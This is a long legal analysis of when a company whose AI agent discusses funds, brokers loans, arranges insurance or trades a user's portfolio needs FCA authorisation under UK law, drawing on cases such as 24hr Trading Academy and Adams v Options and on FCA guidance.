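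A personal agent is much closer to the follow-on service. The user has one continuing conversation with it, and the company may well advertise that the agent remembers them. If the user mentioned their salary and a new baby in January, they can reasonably expect the agent to consider both when it names a fund in May. It doesn't matter much whether the model retrieved those details, because the FCA treats a recommendation as personal if a firm presents it as based on the customer's circumstances, even if the firm failed to use them.

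For a firm with some other authorisation, memory can therefore bring the remark that ABC Global is the best fund under regulation. For the example company, that remark was already regulated, but memory can also make replies that looked safe count as advice. Suppose the agent remembers that the user retires in 2031 and drops the riskier funds from its list without saying so. The list is no longer complete and neutral, because the agent has chosen funds to fit this user. This is likely to be advice, even though the agent never used the word "recommend".

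Some personal recommendations are implicit. The FCA's examples include highlighting one of several investments with the phrase "people like you tend to buy this product". A website is also likely to be making a personal recommendation if a customer filters products by risk and it then suggests how much of their money to put into each. A company cannot treat an agent's replies of this kind as recommendations to the public just because anyone can open the chat, since each user gets their own reply.

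### Trading signals sent by WhatsApp

The High Court considered what counts as advice in *Financial Conduct Authority v 24hr Trading Academy Ltd & Anor* (2021). The company taught foreign exchange trading without authorisation and sent its customers "signals" over WhatsApp. A typical signal gave a currency pair and four prices: one for buying, one for cutting losses and two for taking profits. Customers also had a manual on how to turn a signal into a trade in contracts for differences, which pay out according to how a price moves.

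The company's website claimed that at least 70–80% of its signals succeeded each week. Its director, Mohammad Fuaath Haja Maideen Maricar, promised customers at least 200 "pips", or small movements in the exchange rate, every week. At the end of each trading day Maricar reported which signals had reached their profit targets, and invited customers to say how much they had made.

The defendants argued that the signals were teaching material. They pointed to messages urging customers to develop their own skills, and to a disclaimer describing the content as general market information for education and entertainment. Judge Jonathan Richards rejected this argument without a full trial because it had no realistic prospect of success. He found that a reasonable recipient would have understood the signals as recommendations to make specific trades. Customers may have had to use their own judgement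 before following a signal, but he considered that true of any advice short of a command.

The High Court ordered the company to stop sending signals. It also ordered Maricar to hand over £530,695 in commission from two brokers, but for arranging deals and unlawful promotion, not for the advice. New Law Journal (2021) reported in May that an application for permission to appeal had followed, so anyone relying on the judgment should check its later history.

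Much of the reasoning applies to AI agents. The company sent the same signals to a whole group, so advice could be regulated even if it was not tailored to individuals. The test was objective, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that it never intended its model to advise. The judge also drew on *Re Market Wizard Systems* (1998), a case about software that generated trading signals.

However, the judge relied heavily on the promises of profit, the manual and the daily results. A chatbot provider that makes no claims about performance has a better argument that, in context, its replies aren't advice, at least when a reply is ambiguous. A reply that tells the user to buy ABC Global would probably still count as advice.

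In the WhatsApp case a person chose the trades, so the judge did not have to decide who gives the advice when software produces it. Under the FCA's guidance in *PERG 8.30 Medium used to give advice or information*, if software generates signals to buy, sell or hold particular investments, the person responsible for providing the software is generally the one who advises. The exception is when users must set the parameters and enter the information themselves, and have enough control that the signals are really their own. This might cover a user who programs an alert for when a share's price crosses its 200-day average, but it would not cover one who types "what should I buy?"

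### What a disclaimer can and cannot do

A disclaimer can help in a borderline case. The judge accepted that a statement that a message is not advice is relevant to how a reasonable person would understand it. The FCA similarly considers whether a provider giving factual replies to factual questions makes clear that it does not give advice. A disclaimer may also stop an authorised firm from accidentally presenting an investment as suitable for a customer.

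A disclaimer cannot turn a recommendation into information. The High Court held that if something is objectively advice, the parties cannot agree to treat it as anything else. The FCA adds that a disclaimer is unlikely to work if the firm has told the customer that an investment would suit their needs, or if the customer can reasonably expect the firm to have considered their circumstances. Legalistic wording is also unlikely to be enough. The FCA wants firms that offer filtering to explain clearly and prominently how limited the service is and that customers may end up with unsuitable investments.

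Suppose a company with no licence has an agent that recommends ABC Global and adds that it has not considered the user's circumstances. If the user has told the agent nothing about themselves, that disclaimer may well stop the recommendation from being personal, but the company needs authorisation for non-personal advice too. An agent that declines to rank or select funds, even when the user asks repeatedly, gives the company a much stronger defence than any disclaimer.

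The judge expressed no view on whether the WhatsApp disclaimer limited the company's liability to its customers. A disclaimer might therefore help a company defend a claim for losses, even if it doesn't help the company show that it complied with the general prohibition.

### Mortgages, insurance, pensions and debt

The Regulated Activities Order has separate articles for advice on mortgages, pension transfers and debts, and the narrower test for authorised firms does not extend to those articles. Insurance stays within article 53. An agent that talks about a user's finances in general can easily reach any of these areas:

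- **Mortgages.** Article 53A covers advice to a borrower on entering into a particular regulated mortgage, or on varying one in a way that changes their obligations. Better Regulation's *Article 13 Advising on regulated mortgage contracts* reproduces the original text. An agent can explain how fixed and variable rates differ, but recommending a named lender's five-year fix is likely to be regulated.
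- **Insurance.** This comes under article 53 itself, so the narrower test does apply. Telling a user to buy a named travel policy can be advice on a particular investment, even though few people would describe the policy that way.
- **Pension transfers.** Article 53E covers advice on whether to convert or transfer certain pension benefits with guarantees, such as a final salary pension. The user may not have chosen a new investment yet.
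- **Debt.** Advising a borrower on paying off a debt under a credit agreement is a regulated activity called debt counselling, in article 39E.

Debt counselling is probably the easiest of these to overlook, because the advice can seem sensible and harmless and need not name any product. Suppose the user with £10,000 also owes £3,000 on a credit card, and the agent tells them to clear the card before investing. The agent has advised this particular person on paying off a debt they owe, so the company may well be carrying on debt counselling.

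### Publications and information services

Article 54 of the Regulated Activities Order lets newspapers recommend shares without FCA authorisation. The exclusion covers written advice in a periodical, or in a service of regularly updated news or information. The principal purpose of the publication or service, taken as a whole and including its advertising, must be neither to give such advice nor to lead or enable people to buy or sell investments. A publisher can ask the FCA to certify that its publication or service qualifies, and the certificate is conclusive evidence unless the FCA revokes it.

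The provider of a general-purpose chatbot might try to use the exclusion, since investment advice is not the principal purpose of a service that mostly drafts emails and writes code. But the chatbot may not count as a service of "regularly updated news or information", because it writes a new answer for each user on request and no editor publishes it. The exclusion also requires advice in legible form, and its broadcasting equivalent is for television and radio programmes, so a chatbot that speaks its answers would probably fall outside both. The example agent has a weaker case because it can rebalance a portfolio, which makes it partly a means of buying and selling investments.

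### Targeted support

Since 6 April 2026, targeted support has been a regulated activity that falls between general information and individual advice. The Treasury created it by adding article 55A to the Regulated Activities Order. Firms can use it to make recommendations designed for groups of consumers with similar characteristics and circumstances (A&O Shearman, *UK lays SI to create new regulated activity of providing targeted support*, 2026). A firm is not advising on investments when it provides targeted support (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

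For instance, a firm might define a group as people in their thirties who hold more than £10,000 in cash, have no expensive debts and don't need the money for at least five years. It could then prepare one suggestion that suits the group and make it to every customer in it.

Targeted support requires its own permission, so a company can't use it to avoid authorisation. The law firm CMS (2026) notes that the FCA could grant this permission from 23 February, before the activity came fully into force. Targeted support may be useful to a company that is prepared to apply, because the company can design and test each suggestion in advance. But language models tend to personalise their answers. If the agent adapts a group's suggestion because the user has just had a baby, the result may no longer be targeted support, and the company may also need permission to advise.

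### The dispute over general-purpose chatbots

The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose large language models are not receiving regulated financial advice. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, the solicitor Gareth Fatchett (2026) argues that this conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", though he acknowledges that there are legal complications. In August he tested the conclusion by asking several widely available AI models for financial advice.

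Part of the disagreement may come from two meanings of "regulated advice". It can mean advice from a licensed firm, with the protections that go with it. Users of an unlicensed chatbot do not get this, and the FCA has good reason to warn them. It can also mean the kind of advice that a company needs a licence to give, which users of an unlicensed chatbot might well be getting. If the FCA means only that users are unprotected, Fatchett could still be right to suspect that some providers are breaking the law.

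Research for the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) included a survey of more than 5,000 UK consumers of financial services. This appears to be the April survey in which 40% recognised that users of general-purpose AI tools would have no formal route to recourse. Some of the other 60% may not have known either way, rather than believing they were protected. When Rusu gave the figure in October, Professional Adviser (2026) reported it as a share of people who use AI for advice, a narrower group than the survey's sample.

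The 44% who believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated were respondents in the July survey, which covered only people aged 18 to 40 with an interest in investing, so the figure can't be generalised to all UK adults. This group still matters because, according to Professional Adviser, Rusu said that four in five less experienced investors under 40 had used AI to help with investing.

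These beliefs do not make a chatbot's answers advice. A dictionary definition of "bond" is still information, even if a reader wrongly thinks it is regulated. But because the FCA considers what a customer could reasonably have understood, it could count against a provider if many of its users took its answers as recommendations.

If the FCA's position is that general-purpose chatbots never give advice within article 53, it is hard to defend, because the article has no exception for them. Suppose a user asks which fund to buy with £10,000, and a chatbot names one and explains why it is a good choice. The user is a potential investor, the fund is a particular security, and the reply is an opinion on the merits of buying it. The reply therefore falls within the article, even though the provider built the chatbot to do other things as well. Fatchett's approach of looking at actual answers therefore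 seems right.

The provider has better arguments elsewhere in the legislation. It could argue that it does not carry on the business of advising on investments, if such questions are a tiny part of what its chatbot does. It could also try to rely on the exclusion for information services or the one for overseas companies. These arguments all depend on facts about the particular provider, such as how many recommendations its chatbot makes and whether it advertises the chatbot for managing money. They might protect the provider of one general-purpose chatbot but not another, so they do not support a rule that covers all such chatbots.

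In October Rusu said that the FCA's answer was to "make the existing boundary clear" rather than simply expand its remit. For now, the published position suggests that the FCA is unlikely to pursue a provider over an occasional stray recommendation. But it would be unwise to build a fund-picking feature on that basis. A court would apply article 53 to the answers that users actually received, and the FCA has since put financial advice on its list of agent activities that may need authorisation.

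## When an agent arranges investments, loans or insurance

A company can need authorisation because its agent helps arrange a deal, even if the agent never recommends anything. Under the Regulated Activities Order, article 25 covers arranging deals in investments and insurance, article 25A covers arranging mortgages, and article 36A covers arranging most other loans to individuals, which is known as credit broking. None of these articles covers ordinary savings accounts, so opening an easy-access account for a user is not arranging, even if the agent does all the work.

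### The two limbs of article 25

Article 25 has two parts. The first covers making arrangements for another person to buy or sell a particular investment. If the user asks for £500 of ABC Global, and the agent completes the order and sends it to an investment platform, the company that runs the agent has probably made such arrangements.

The second limb covers arrangements made with a view to participants buying or selling investments. It doesn't require a particular deal. A company that connects its agent to five brokers so that users can trade through them may come under this limb as soon as the connections are live, before anyone has bought anything.

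The FCA's insurance guidance gives an example of each limb that resembles what agents do. Helping a customer complete a proposal form and sending it to the insurer comes under the first limb. Helping customers fill in or check forms, as part of continuing arrangements with insurers, comes under the second. A company is therefore unlikely to avoid both limbs by leaving the user to press "send", at least if it has a standing deal with the firm that receives the form.

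### Exclusions for arranging

Articles 26, 27 and 33 of the Order are narrower than their titles suggest. A technology company will probably look at them first, because the titles ("arrangements not causing a deal", "enabling parties to communicate" and "introducing") seem to describe what it does.

Article 26 excludes arrangements that do not or would not bring about the deal. The FCA considers that a company brings about a deal if its involvement is important enough that the deal would not happen without it. An agent that reminds its user that the tax year ends on 5 April does not bring about the fund purchase that follows. That is much harder to argue for an agent that chooses the platform, fills in the form and uploads the user's proof of identity. Article 26 applies only to the first limb, so a company that relies on it still has to consider the second limb.

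Article 27 excludes from the second limb a company that merely provides the means by which the parties to a deal communicate, such as a phone network or an email service. According to the FCA, a company loses this exclusion if it adds value. The FCA's examples for publishers and website operators include endorsing a product, putting their own brand on it and negotiating special rates for their readers. An agent that ranks funds, or turns a request for "something cheap and sensible" into a completed order, adds value in much the same way. Few personal agents are likely to qualify for the exclusion, because people use them to do more than pass on messages.

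The exclusion in article 33 covers introductions, again only under the second limb. The firm that receives the introduction must generally be authorised, exempt or otherwise acting lawfully, and the purpose of the introduction must be independent advice or the independent exercise of discretion over investments. An agent can therefore use the exclusion to pass a user to an authorised financial adviser who will look at the whole market, but not to a broker that only carries out orders. Taking a fee for the introduction doesn't automatically rule out the exclusion. But if the fee depends on the user buying one provider's fund, the company will struggle to show that the purpose was independent advice.

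Article 29, which doesn't cover insurance, may be more useful to a company whose agent works with a licensed broker. It covers arrangements for a deal that the user makes with or through an authorised firm, provided that the user is clearly not seeking advice from the company, or is acting on an authorised firm's advice. The company loses the exclusion if it receives a commission or other reward for the deal from anyone other than the user and does not account to the user for it. A company that charges a flat subscription, offers no opinions and passes on orders for funds the user has named might qualify. However, passing on orders is one of the services that can make a company an investment firm, and article 4(4) may then remove the exclusion.

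### How far an introducer can go: Adams v Options

The Court of Appeal considered the limits of introducing in *Adams v Options UK Personal Pensions* (2021). Russell Adams answered an online advertisement and came into contact with CLP Brokers, an unauthorised business based in Spain. In 2012 he moved more than £50,000 from a pension with Friends Life into a self-invested personal pension run by Carey Pensions, later renamed Options. The money went into leases of storage units in Blackburn, which proved to be worth far less than he paid.

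Carey was authorised and had told Adams that it gave no advice. Carey argued that CLP had only introduced him, and the trial judge dismissed Adams's claim. The Court of Appeal disagreed and found that CLP had carried on two regulated activities without authorisation.

The first was advising. The storage units were not an investment listed in the Order, so praising them was not regulated advice by itself. But Adams was going to buy them through a Carey pension, so CLP's recommendation of the units was also a recommendation to leave Friends Life and join Carey. Rights under a personal pension are a listed investment. An AI agent could do the same by suggesting that a user hold an unregulated asset inside a particular provider's pension.

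The second activity was arranging under the first limb. CLP obtained Adams's written authority for Friends Life to release information, dealt with the anti-money-laundering formalities and filled in much of Carey's application form. The court considered this enough to bring about the transaction, although Adams made the decision and Carey could have refused the application. Because of what CLP had done, Adams could undo his agreement with Carey, even though Carey was an authorised firm.

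CLP's three steps were clerical and required no financial judgement. An AI agent with access to its user's email and documents could complete all of them in a few minutes. *Adams* makes it harder for the company behind the agent to argue that the user would have done the paperwork anyway, since the same was presumably true of many of CLP's customers.

The decision does not rule out genuine introducers. CLP did much more than pass on a name, and it also recommended the purchase and offered Adams cash. A company whose agent only gives its user the phone number of a licensed pension provider is in a considerably better position. The risk increases with each part of the application that the agent takes over.

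### Credit broking and the £3,000 loan

Articles 26, 27 and 33 do not apply to credit broking, so a company that only introduces borrowers to lenders can't use them. Article 36A covers several kinds of work for someone who wants a regulated loan:

- introducing them to a lender, or to another credit broker;
- presenting or offering them a credit agreement;
- helping them by doing preparatory work towards an agreement;
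- entering into the agreement on the lender's behalf.

The most relevant credit broking exclusion for agents, in article 36C, covers the last three kinds of work if the company receives no fee for them, but it does not cover introductions. An agent that is free to use and earns nothing from lenders can therefore still make its company a credit broker by making introductions, if the company acts by way of business.

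The example agent's loan feature could take at least four forms. All of them begin with a user who wants to borrow £3,000.

In the first version, the agent lists twelve lenders and their advertised rates, taken from public websites. The list has no application links, and the company has no deals with the lenders. This is probably not credit broking, because the agent has given the user information without putting them in touch with anyone. This is less certain if the agent names only the lender most likely to accept the user and tells them how to apply.

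In the second version, the agent gives the user a link to a lender, and the lender pays the company for each borrower who arrives through it. The company is very likely making introductions. It could reasonably argue that the link was only an advertisement if every user saw it, like a banner on a newspaper's website, but that argument is weaker when the agent produces the link because this user has just said they want a loan. Giving up the payment would help the company argue that it wasn't acting by way of business, but wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

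In the third version, the agent fills in the application form. If it also chose the lender, the company has probably made an introduction as well as doing preparatory work. But a user might find the lender themselves, open the form in a browser and ask the agent to complete it. The company then hasn't introduced anyone. If it receives no fee for the work, as when the browser agent is free, article 36C may well apply. A paid subscription makes this less certain, because part of it is arguably a fee for filling in forms.

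In the fourth version, the user says "get me £3,000 for the boiler at under 10%", and the agent picks a lender and submits the application without asking again. For credit broking, this is hardly different from submitting a form that the user has approved, except that the company can no longer say that the user chose the lender. Agreeing to act as a credit broker is also a regulated activity, under article 64, so the company may need authorisation as soon as it accepts the instruction, even if the agent finds no suitable lender.

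An agent that can apply for a loan may not be able to accept it for the user. Section 61 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 requires the borrower's signature on most regulated agreements but lets someone sign on behalf of the lender, which suggests that the borrower has to sign personally. If an agent accepted the loan, the lender could find the agreement hard to enforce, so lenders have their own reasons to insist that the user signs.

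### Buy now, pay later

Since 15 July 2026, the same questions have also come up when an agent shops for someone. On that date, interest-free credit for buying goods or services became regulated if a lender other than the seller provides it and the customer repays it within 12 months in no more than 12 instalments. Most buy now, pay later products fit this description. Credit that a shop gives its own customers is still exempt.

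The Treasury also exempted most shops from needing a credit broking licence when they offer another firm's buy now, pay later credit at the checkout. The main exception is for businesses that sell in customers' homes. The exemption is for the seller, so it does not cover a company whose agent shops on other people's websites.

If the user tells the agent to buy a £90 pair of trainers and choose "pay in three", the shop has probably introduced the user to the lender, and the agent has done some preparatory work. Article 36C may then protect the agent's company if it receives no fee. The company would be in a much worse position if it had a deal with a "pay in three" lender and the agent opened an account there for every user who was short of money. The loans are small, but an agent that shops every week could make far more introductions than one that occasionally finds its user a loan.

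### Mortgages and insurance

Article 25A applies the same two limbs as article 25 to arrangements for a person to enter into a regulated mortgage as borrower. The first limb also covers some changes to an existing mortgage. An agent that detects that its user's fixed rate is ending, chooses a new deal and submits the application is probably arranging a mortgage. The exclusion in article 26 is unlikely to apply, for the same reasons that CLP's form-filling counted as arranging.

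"Insurance distribution" covers several activities in the Order when they relate to insurance contracts. Arranging is the one an agent is most likely to carry on. Another, under article 39A, is assisting in the administration and performance of a policy, which can include helping a policyholder with a claim. An agent that only reminds its user to report a burglary is unlikely to come under that article. If the agent reports the loss, assembles the evidence and negotiates with the insurer, the company needs to check both article 39A and the separate rules on claims management.

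An FCA report described in Insurance News' *AI agents to be 'powerful gatekeepers'* predicts that by 2030 agents may be able to switch a consumer's insurance provider, using authority the consumer has delegated. The FCA sees benefits in this, because only 30% of UK adults have life or income protection policies and an agent that knows their circumstances could point out gaps in their cover. But each time an agent switches a user's provider, the company behind the agent arranges a new insurance contract. If users pay for the service, that payment is likely to satisfy the remuneration test for insurance.

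### Comparing products and passing on details

Many companies would like only to compare products or sell users' details to firms that want customers, without handling applications. Whether they need authorisation for this depends heavily on the product.

| Product | Passing a user's details to a firm | Comparing products |
|---|---|---|
| Funds and shares | Outside regulation if the firm is licensed and the aim is independent advice or management | Can be arranging if the user can go on to buy through the agent |
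| Consumer loans | Credit broking if the user wants to borrow, even without a fee | Probably not credit broking until the agent puts the user in touch with a lender or broker |
| Mortgages | Outside regulation if the firm has the right permission and the company makes certain disclosures first | Can be arranging if the agent helps the user go on to apply |
| Insurance | Outside regulation if the company only provides information and takes no other step | Likely to be arranging if the user can go on to buy, even indirectly |

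The mortgage exclusion, in article 33A, requires the company to tell the user before the introduction what it will earn from making it and whether it belongs to the same group as the firm. The company must also not handle the user's money, apart from its own fees. An agent could quite easily make these disclosures in the chat, but it has to do so every time before passing on the user's details, and a language model may omit them.

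For insurance, the relevant exclusion is article 33B, which allows a company to send a user's name and details to an insurer, or tell the user about a policy, as long as it does nothing else to help conclude the contract. Comparison services usually do more. The EU directive on which the UK based its insurance rules expressly treats ranking policies as distribution if the customer can directly or indirectly take out a policy through the website. An agent that collects quotes, ranks them and sends the user to the top-ranked insurer with the form half completed provides essentially the same service.

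Commission can also affect what a comparison includes. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* reports the Mills Review's warning that an AI comparison could appear to cover the whole market but return a narrower set of options shaped by commercial deals. For example, it might list four insurers accurately but omit thirty others because they refused to pay commission. Such deals also make it harder for the company to claim that it only passes on information, because it has decided which firms its users will hear about.

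### When is software only a technical service?

The FCA's most recent reasoning on this question concerns cryptoassets. In February 2026 the Treasury made *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Cryptoassets) Regulations 2026*, which create new regulated activities, including arranging deals in certain cryptoassets. This activity copies article 25 in many ways, but the question of software comes up more often in crypto trading, because a web page or an app may be the only thing between the user and an automated market.

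The FCA's draft guidance was of little help to software companies. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) noted in April that the draft recognised an exclusion for technical services only in arranging staking, which means committing cryptoassets to help run a blockchain in return for rewards. There was no equivalent for arranging deals. The FCA published its final guidance in September, in *PS26/18* (2026), and said it would consult again after the government amended the regulations.

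That consultation, CP26/36, covers a technical-services exclusion for interfaces through which people trade cryptoassets. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Financial Conduct Authority Draft Says Some Crypto Routers May Need Authorization*, the FCA proposes to look at the whole arrangement and each participant's role in it. The use of software or smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) would not decide the matter by itself. Exercising discretion would count against a provider, and possible signs of it include assessing prices or liquidity, choosing where to send an order, and promoting best execution, meaning the best available result for the customer.

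These signs distinguish two products that might look the same on a phone. The first shows the user the prices at a market they have selected and transmits exactly the order they enter, so it could reasonably be called a technical service. The second lets the user type "swap £200 of ether for a stablecoin", checks six markets and sends the order to the cheapest. Its provider has assessed prices and chosen where to send the order, which are two of the FCA's three examples. Nearly every useful AI agent would resemble the second product.

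The industry has objected to this approach for months. GDF (2026), an association of cryptoasset businesses, argued in its response to the April draft that the FCA had reversed the established method. In traditional finance, added value is a sign that a company can't use the communications exclusion. GDF said that the draft instead regulated most participants in a transaction unless they could show that they did not add value, and so left the exclusion with almost no effect for modern interfaces.

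Another trade body, CryptoUK, asked for examples of how the FCA would weigh control, system design, operational involvement and pay linked to trading. It raised the subject again on 18 November in its response to CP26/36. Basis Desk's *CryptoUK Responds to FCA CP26/36 Guidance* (2026) reports that CryptoUK warned against narrowing the technical-services exclusion with restrictive criteria on order routing. It also asked the FCA to confirm that writing software and checking its security are not, on their own, regulated activities.

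CryptoUK's point about routing is reasonable. A program that always picks the lowest of six prices, because the user asked for the lowest price, exercises almost no discretion, so it seems odd to treat it like a broker who weighs price against speed and reliability. An AI agent is usually closer to the broker, because the user gives it a loose instruction and the model determines which factors matter, perhaps differently each time. Even if the FCA softens its position on simple routing, a company with such an agent probably won't benefit much.

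The consultation does not directly affect shares, loans or insurance. Its draft guidance covers an exclusion that article 25 does not have, and the FCA aims to publish the final version in early 2027. PwC notes that the earlier draft also warned firms not to expect an exclusion for one activity to apply to another. The consultation's reasoning is still helpful, because "merely" in article 27 raises a similar question about how much a provider can do before it stops being a channel. A company that would fail the crypto test because its agent chooses where orders go should not expect to qualify more easily under article 27.

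The new crypto regime starts on 25 October 2027. The FCA opened applications on 30 September 2026, and companies whose agents will arrange crypto deals must apply by 28 February 2027 if they want to use the transitional arrangements. Existing registrations and permissions will not convert automatically, so an authorised broker whose agent starts arranging crypto deals may need a further permission, and a company registered only under the anti-money-laundering rules will have to apply for authorisation.

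## When an agent trades or manages money for its user

The example agent's last feature, rebalancing a £10,000 portfolio, could make its company an investment manager. Managing investments is a regulated activity under article 37 of the Regulated Activities Order. It differs from advising and arranging because the user no longer makes the investment decisions.

The article is in *Chapter VII Managing Investments* of the Order. It covers managing another person's assets in circumstances that involve discretion, if the assets include a security, a structured deposit or a "contractually based investment". Contractually based investments include derivatives and many life insurance policies. One such investment can be enough. The FCA gives the example of a portfolio that holds one financial instrument and otherwise only property such as real estate.

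A company can't avoid the article by holding its users' fund units in its own name. The FCA's *PERG 2.7 Activities* explains that whether the article applies depends on who benefits from the assets, so a trustee with discretion over a trust's investments is managing them despite being their legal owner. The discretion must concern what the portfolio contains, so an agent doesn't manage investments merely by deciding how to vote the user's shares at company meetings.

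Few of the exclusions from article 37 could help a consumer app. The exclusion for businesses that do not otherwise carry on regulated activities does not apply to article 37. Article 38 excludes a person who manages assets under a power of attorney, but only if an authorised firm with the right permission, an exempt person or an overseas person takes all the day-to-day investment decisions on that person's behalf. A company whose own AI agent takes those decisions would not qualify, even if its terms of service included a power of attorney.

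### Passing on orders, dealing and custody

Suppose the user types "sell £500 of ABC Global and put it into XYZ Bond", and the agent does exactly that. The company has no discretion, so it is not managing investments, but it is probably carrying on another regulated activity. If it passes the order to the user's broker, it is probably arranging. If it buys or sells on the user's behalf, it is dealing in investments as agent, under article 21.

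A firm can deal as agent by contracting in the client's name, or in its own name on the client's behalf. The FCA adds that a firm which commits its client to a transaction may be doing more than passing on an order. This is hard to apply when an AI agent trades through the user's own brokerage login. The broker receives the order as if the user had placed it, so the company providing the AI agent can argue that it only transmitted a message. That argument is weaker if the AI agent also chose the trade and the user only heard about it afterwards.

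Article 22 excludes some deals that a company makes as agent with or through an authorised firm. The conditions are much the same as those in article 29 for arranging deals, and article 4(4) may remove this exclusion in the same way.

A company comes within article 40 only if it both safeguards investments, for instance by acting as custodian, and administers them, for instance by settling sales or dealing with dividends. An agent that can only place orders in an account at a licensed broker probably does neither, since the broker has custody. The company would need to consider whether article 40 applied if it held the units itself or undertook to arrange custody for its users on a continuing basis. If it also chose the trades, it would need permission for both activities, because article 37 would not cover the custody.

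### What the FCA decided about copy trading

Copy trading is probably the closest UK precedent for an agent that trades on its own. A user picks a trader to copy and sets aside some money. Whenever that trader buys or sells, the platform makes the same trade for the user, in proportion to the money set aside.

The FCA's *Copy trading* page classifies copy trading as portfolio or investment management if the platform trades without manual input from the account holder. The FCA adopts the view that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, took in June 2012, when EU rules still applied in the UK. According to ESMA's *MiFID Questions and Answers* (2012), the client only needs to agree to the service at the start. After that, the provider "exercises investment discretion by automatically executing the trade signals of third parties".

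This is a surprisingly wide idea of discretion. The platform has discretion even though it doesn't form a view on any trade and a simple program could do the copying. This is apparently because it has the power to trade with the client's money and the client hasn't decided what the trades will be. A company therefore can't show that it lacks discretion just by showing that its software works mechanically.

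Both regulators were writing about "portfolio management", a term from EU law, rather than article 37. But Finance Magnates' *FCA Issues First Opinion on Copy Trading, Questions Still Remain (Part 1)* reports an earlier letter in which the FCA told brokers that such a service "does constitute managing investments", the term used in the Order.

The precedent also helps identify the manager when several companies are involved. CISI's *Copy trading rules and risks*, from a professional body for the investment industry, explains that the firm offering the copying facility is managing investments, and the trader whose trades it copies is not. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on supervisory expectations in relation to firms offering copy trading* (2023) says that when one firm automatically sends orders to another, the sender is the portfolio manager and the recipient only executes the orders. By the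 same reasoning, if the example company's agent sends its own choices to a licensed broker, the company, not the broker, is the manager.

### Automated investment services

The FCA has also reviewed online services that invest customers' money automatically, often called robo-advisers. Its *Automated investment services* describes a review of seven firms that offered discretionary management online, where the client makes the firm responsible for investing on their behalf, on an ongoing basis and within agreed parameters. *FCA sets expectations for robo advisers* (Higgs and Carr, 2018) reports that the seven firms made up more than half of that market at the time. A separate review covered three firms that gave automated advice once, when the customer first used the service.

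The FCA expected automated services to follow the same standards as traditional investment managers and advisers, according to Ellis's *FCA slams automated investment providers*. Regulation Tomorrow's *Automated investment services FCA expectations* (2018) reports that the FCA also found some firms offering these services did not make clear whether their service was discretionary.

These reviews are weaker evidence than the copy trading page about whether an agent needs authorisation, because they were mainly about how firms treated their customers and the FCA did not have to rule on where discretion begins. They do suggest that the FCA would be unsympathetic to an unlicensed company that argued no human there chose the trades.

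### Five ways to run a £10,000 portfolio

The example agent could run the same portfolio under very different instructions. The table covers the case where the portfolio contains funds and the company has no licence.

| The user's instruction | Is the company managing investments? | What else it may be doing |
|---|---|---|
| "Sell £500 of ABC Global and buy XYZ Bond" | No | Arranging, or dealing as agent |
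| "Keep 60% in ABC Global and 40% in XYZ Bond, and rebalance every 1 March" | Probably not | Arranging, or dealing as agent |
| "Suggest trades, and wait for my yes each time" | No | Advising, and arranging or dealing as agent |
| "Choose the trades, with no more than £2,000 in any fund" | Very likely | Dealing as agent |
| "Grow this by 5% a year" | Very likely | Dealing as agent |

A company that keeps its agent in the first three rows may still need authorisation for the other activities, but the permissions it needs will be different.

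### A rebalance that leaves nothing to decide

Suppose the user starts with £6,000 in ABC Global, which is 3,000 units at £2.00, and £4,000 in XYZ Bond, which is 4,000 units at £1.00. By 1 March, ABC Global has risen to £2.40 and XYZ Bond has not moved. The portfolio is now worth £11,200, with about 64% of it in ABC Global. Ignoring dealing costs, the rule produces these trades:

| Fund | Value on 1 March | Target value | Trade |
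|---|---|---|---|
| ABC Global | £7,200 | 60% of £11,200 = £6,720 | Sell £480, or 200 units |
| XYZ Bond | £4,000 | 40% of £11,200 = £4,480 | Buy £480, or 480 units |

The user chose both funds, the split between them and the date. Those choices and the prices determine the two trades, so the company has no decision to make about what the portfolio contains.

This resembles an exception on the FCA's copy trading page. The client makes the investment decision if they set the detailed limits for each transaction, such as an order to buy instrument A when its price on market B reaches level C. The rebalancing rule goes somewhat further, because one instruction covers every future March and the size of each trade depends on future prices. The exception probably still applies, but the page does not cover such a standing rule.

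The result may well be different if the company devised the rule. The FCA treats mirror trading, in which a platform implements a fixed strategy, the same way as copy trading. Picking "Balanced" from a menu and leaving the company to decide what it contains is much closer to mirror trading than to setting your own limits.

Small changes to the user's own rule can also introduce discretion:

- The user asks for "60% shares and 40% bonds" without naming any funds, so the agent has to choose them.
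- The agent can put off the rebalance if it expects prices to recover.
- The portfolio has five share funds, and the rule doesn't say which of them to sell.
- A language model interprets the rule afresh each year and can depart from it.

The last of these is fairly easy to prevent. The company can have ordinary code calculate the trades and block the language model from changing them. It could still use the model to explain the result to the user.

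### What counts as the user's approval

If the agent has to get the user's approval before each trade, the company is not managing investments, even if the user approves every suggestion within seconds and without much thought. The suggestions are still very likely to be advice.

The user has to approve specific trades. If the agent lists four trades with their amounts and the user approves them all with one tap, the user has probably still taken the decisions. ESMA distinguishes this from a blank cheque, in which the client approves transactions in bulk before anyone knows what they will be. That does not count as intervening in each transaction. An "approve all future suggestions" setting would be a blank cheque, and adding it could move a company from advising to managing, even if nothing else about its agent changed.

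The agent may have some freedom after the user approves a trade. If the user has agreed to sell £480 of ABC Global today, letting the agent choose the exact minute probably doesn't matter, since the portfolio will end up the same. An instruction to "sell it this month if you think that's wise" is different, because the agent decides whether to sell at all.

A user can approve each transaction or set limits in advance, the two options in the FCA's consumer guidance. When the agent trades funds, this choice can determine whether the company needs permission to manage investments. According to ESMA's 2012 answer and the FCA's page, a service is still portfolio management if the client only sets parameters such as how much to invest or how much they are prepared to lose. A £2,000 limit on each fund is more detailed than that, but the agent still chooses the funds.

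### The argument that the model only follows instructions

A company might argue that its agent has no discretion even when the user gives it only a goal, such as growth of 5% a year. On this view, the model works out how to achieve the goal, but every trade still carries out the user's wishes, so the model is a more complicated version of the rebalancing rule.

A goal of growing £10,000 by 5% in a year doesn't determine which trades the agent makes. The agent could pursue it with a global share fund, a mixture of corporate bonds or a handful of bank shares. These carry very different risks, and the user has not chosen between them. Human managers also follow instructions, in the form of goals and limits set by their clients, and nobody doubts that they have discretion.

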